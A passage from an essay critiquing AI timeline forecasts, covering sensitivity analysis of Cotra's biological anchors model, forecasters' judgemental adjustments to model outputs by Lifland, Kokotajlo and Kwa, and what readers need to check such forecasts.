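In his retrospective, Alexander credits Cotra with a sensitivity analysis "at least in spirit", because she discussed which inputs mattered and gave readers tools for changing them. But her model gave less than a 10% chance of timelines as short as those now common. He argues that if the growth inputs had been distributions, a formal analysis could plausibly have identified them as crucial and quantified their effect.

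How a formal sensitivity analysis ranks algorithmic progress depends on the distributions assigned to the inputs. In Cotra's own range, algorithmic progress halves the compute required every two to three years. If physical compute also grows 2.8-fold a year, closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes 20 to 22 years. The wider range in her sources, one halving every 13 to 36 months, gives 17 to 22 years. With either range, a formal analysis would have ranked algorithmic progress well below the horizon length, which can move the date by 16 years.

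The error would have stood out only if she had considered much faster progress. Her main source included such a rate, almost fourfold a year for machine translation. Using it would have lowered the bottom of the range to 11 years and shown readers that algorithmic progress alone could halve the wait.

nostalgebraist found the weak point without any formal analysis, by comparing how much the forecast relied on each input with how much work had gone into it. As Alexander recounts, nostalgebraist praised Cotra for disclosing how she had spent her time, and complained only that "she spent time on the wrong things". Her admission helped critics more than a sensitivity plot based on a narrow range would have done.

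### Judgement after the model has run

The forecasters reply that critics take the dates too literally. Epoch AI, for example, called the Direct Approach a framework. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky finds Cotra's method useful even though he agrees with most of the specific weaknesses people have pointed out to him. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* also objects that much of the criticism is about assumptions Cotra did not make, and about how her compute estimates relate to an overall forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

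This defence is partly fair, since a model can organise a debate even if its median is wrong. But the same reply describes biological anchors as the biggest input to its author's thinking about timelines, apart from trust in other people's views. A framework with that much influence also needs reliable inputs. Being able to change them helps only readers who know which ones to change and have some basis for choosing better values.

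In December 2025, Lifland published his model's median for the automated coder, late 2030, and his own adjusted median, mid 2032. He chose the later date mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because it left out possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 model's date for a superhuman coder, from December 2028 to 2030, and later thought the adjusted date looked more accurate.

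Lifland's adjustment of about a year and a half is similar in size to the effect of the Chinchilla revision on Cotra's forecast. He made a much larger adjustment at the late end, moving the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He also raised the chance of a takeoff from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, largely because the model omits the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. A reader who saw only the model's output would expect an earlier start and a slower takeoff than Lifland did.

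Kokotajlo moved his median from 2029 to 2030. His intuition favoured an earlier date, but he mostly deferred to the model, then added a year out of caution and widened the range. He also mentioned private information that pointed to somewhat shorter timelines. Disclosing its direction is better than omitting it, but readers can't judge how good the information is or how much weight to give it.

Kwa's published range is narrower than his actual uncertainty. When a developer of the AI Futures Model said that Kwa's model seemed implausibly confident of 99% automation before 2040, Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain. He had not worked out probabilities for that view, so readers have only the model's narrower distribution.

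Such adjustments are reasonable, because a model's output can't reflect errors nobody has identified. They also make the effect of an exponent harder to trace. If a forecaster revises an exponent and a judgement in the same month, readers can't tell from the change in the final date how much each contributed.

### What a reader needs to check a forecast

To test a fitted exponent, a reader needs the data behind it, or at least the full set of constants and the correlations between their errors, not just each constant's standard error. The reader also needs the units and range of the original measurements.

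Each input's range also needs a stated basis, because a range from repeated fits to resampled data means something different from one chosen in an internal poll, even though both look the same on a plot.

The forecaster should report the effect of each important exponent in years, after refitting the coefficient, and repeat the test at different growth rates. Inputs that depend on a common measurement should change together, and at least one test should use a different equation.

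Readers also need working code with a record of its default values on each date. Epoch AI's list of updates would be much more useful if it gave the median before and after every change. The AI Futures Project did something close to this when it broke down the difference between the AI 2027 model and its successor.

Finally, forecasters should report the model's output separately from their personal forecast, and give the size of each adjustment and the reason for it. Lifland published a supplement listing the adjustments he had considered. Such a record lets readers compare both predicted dates with what happens and learn, over several forecasts, whether the forecaster's judgement improved on the model.
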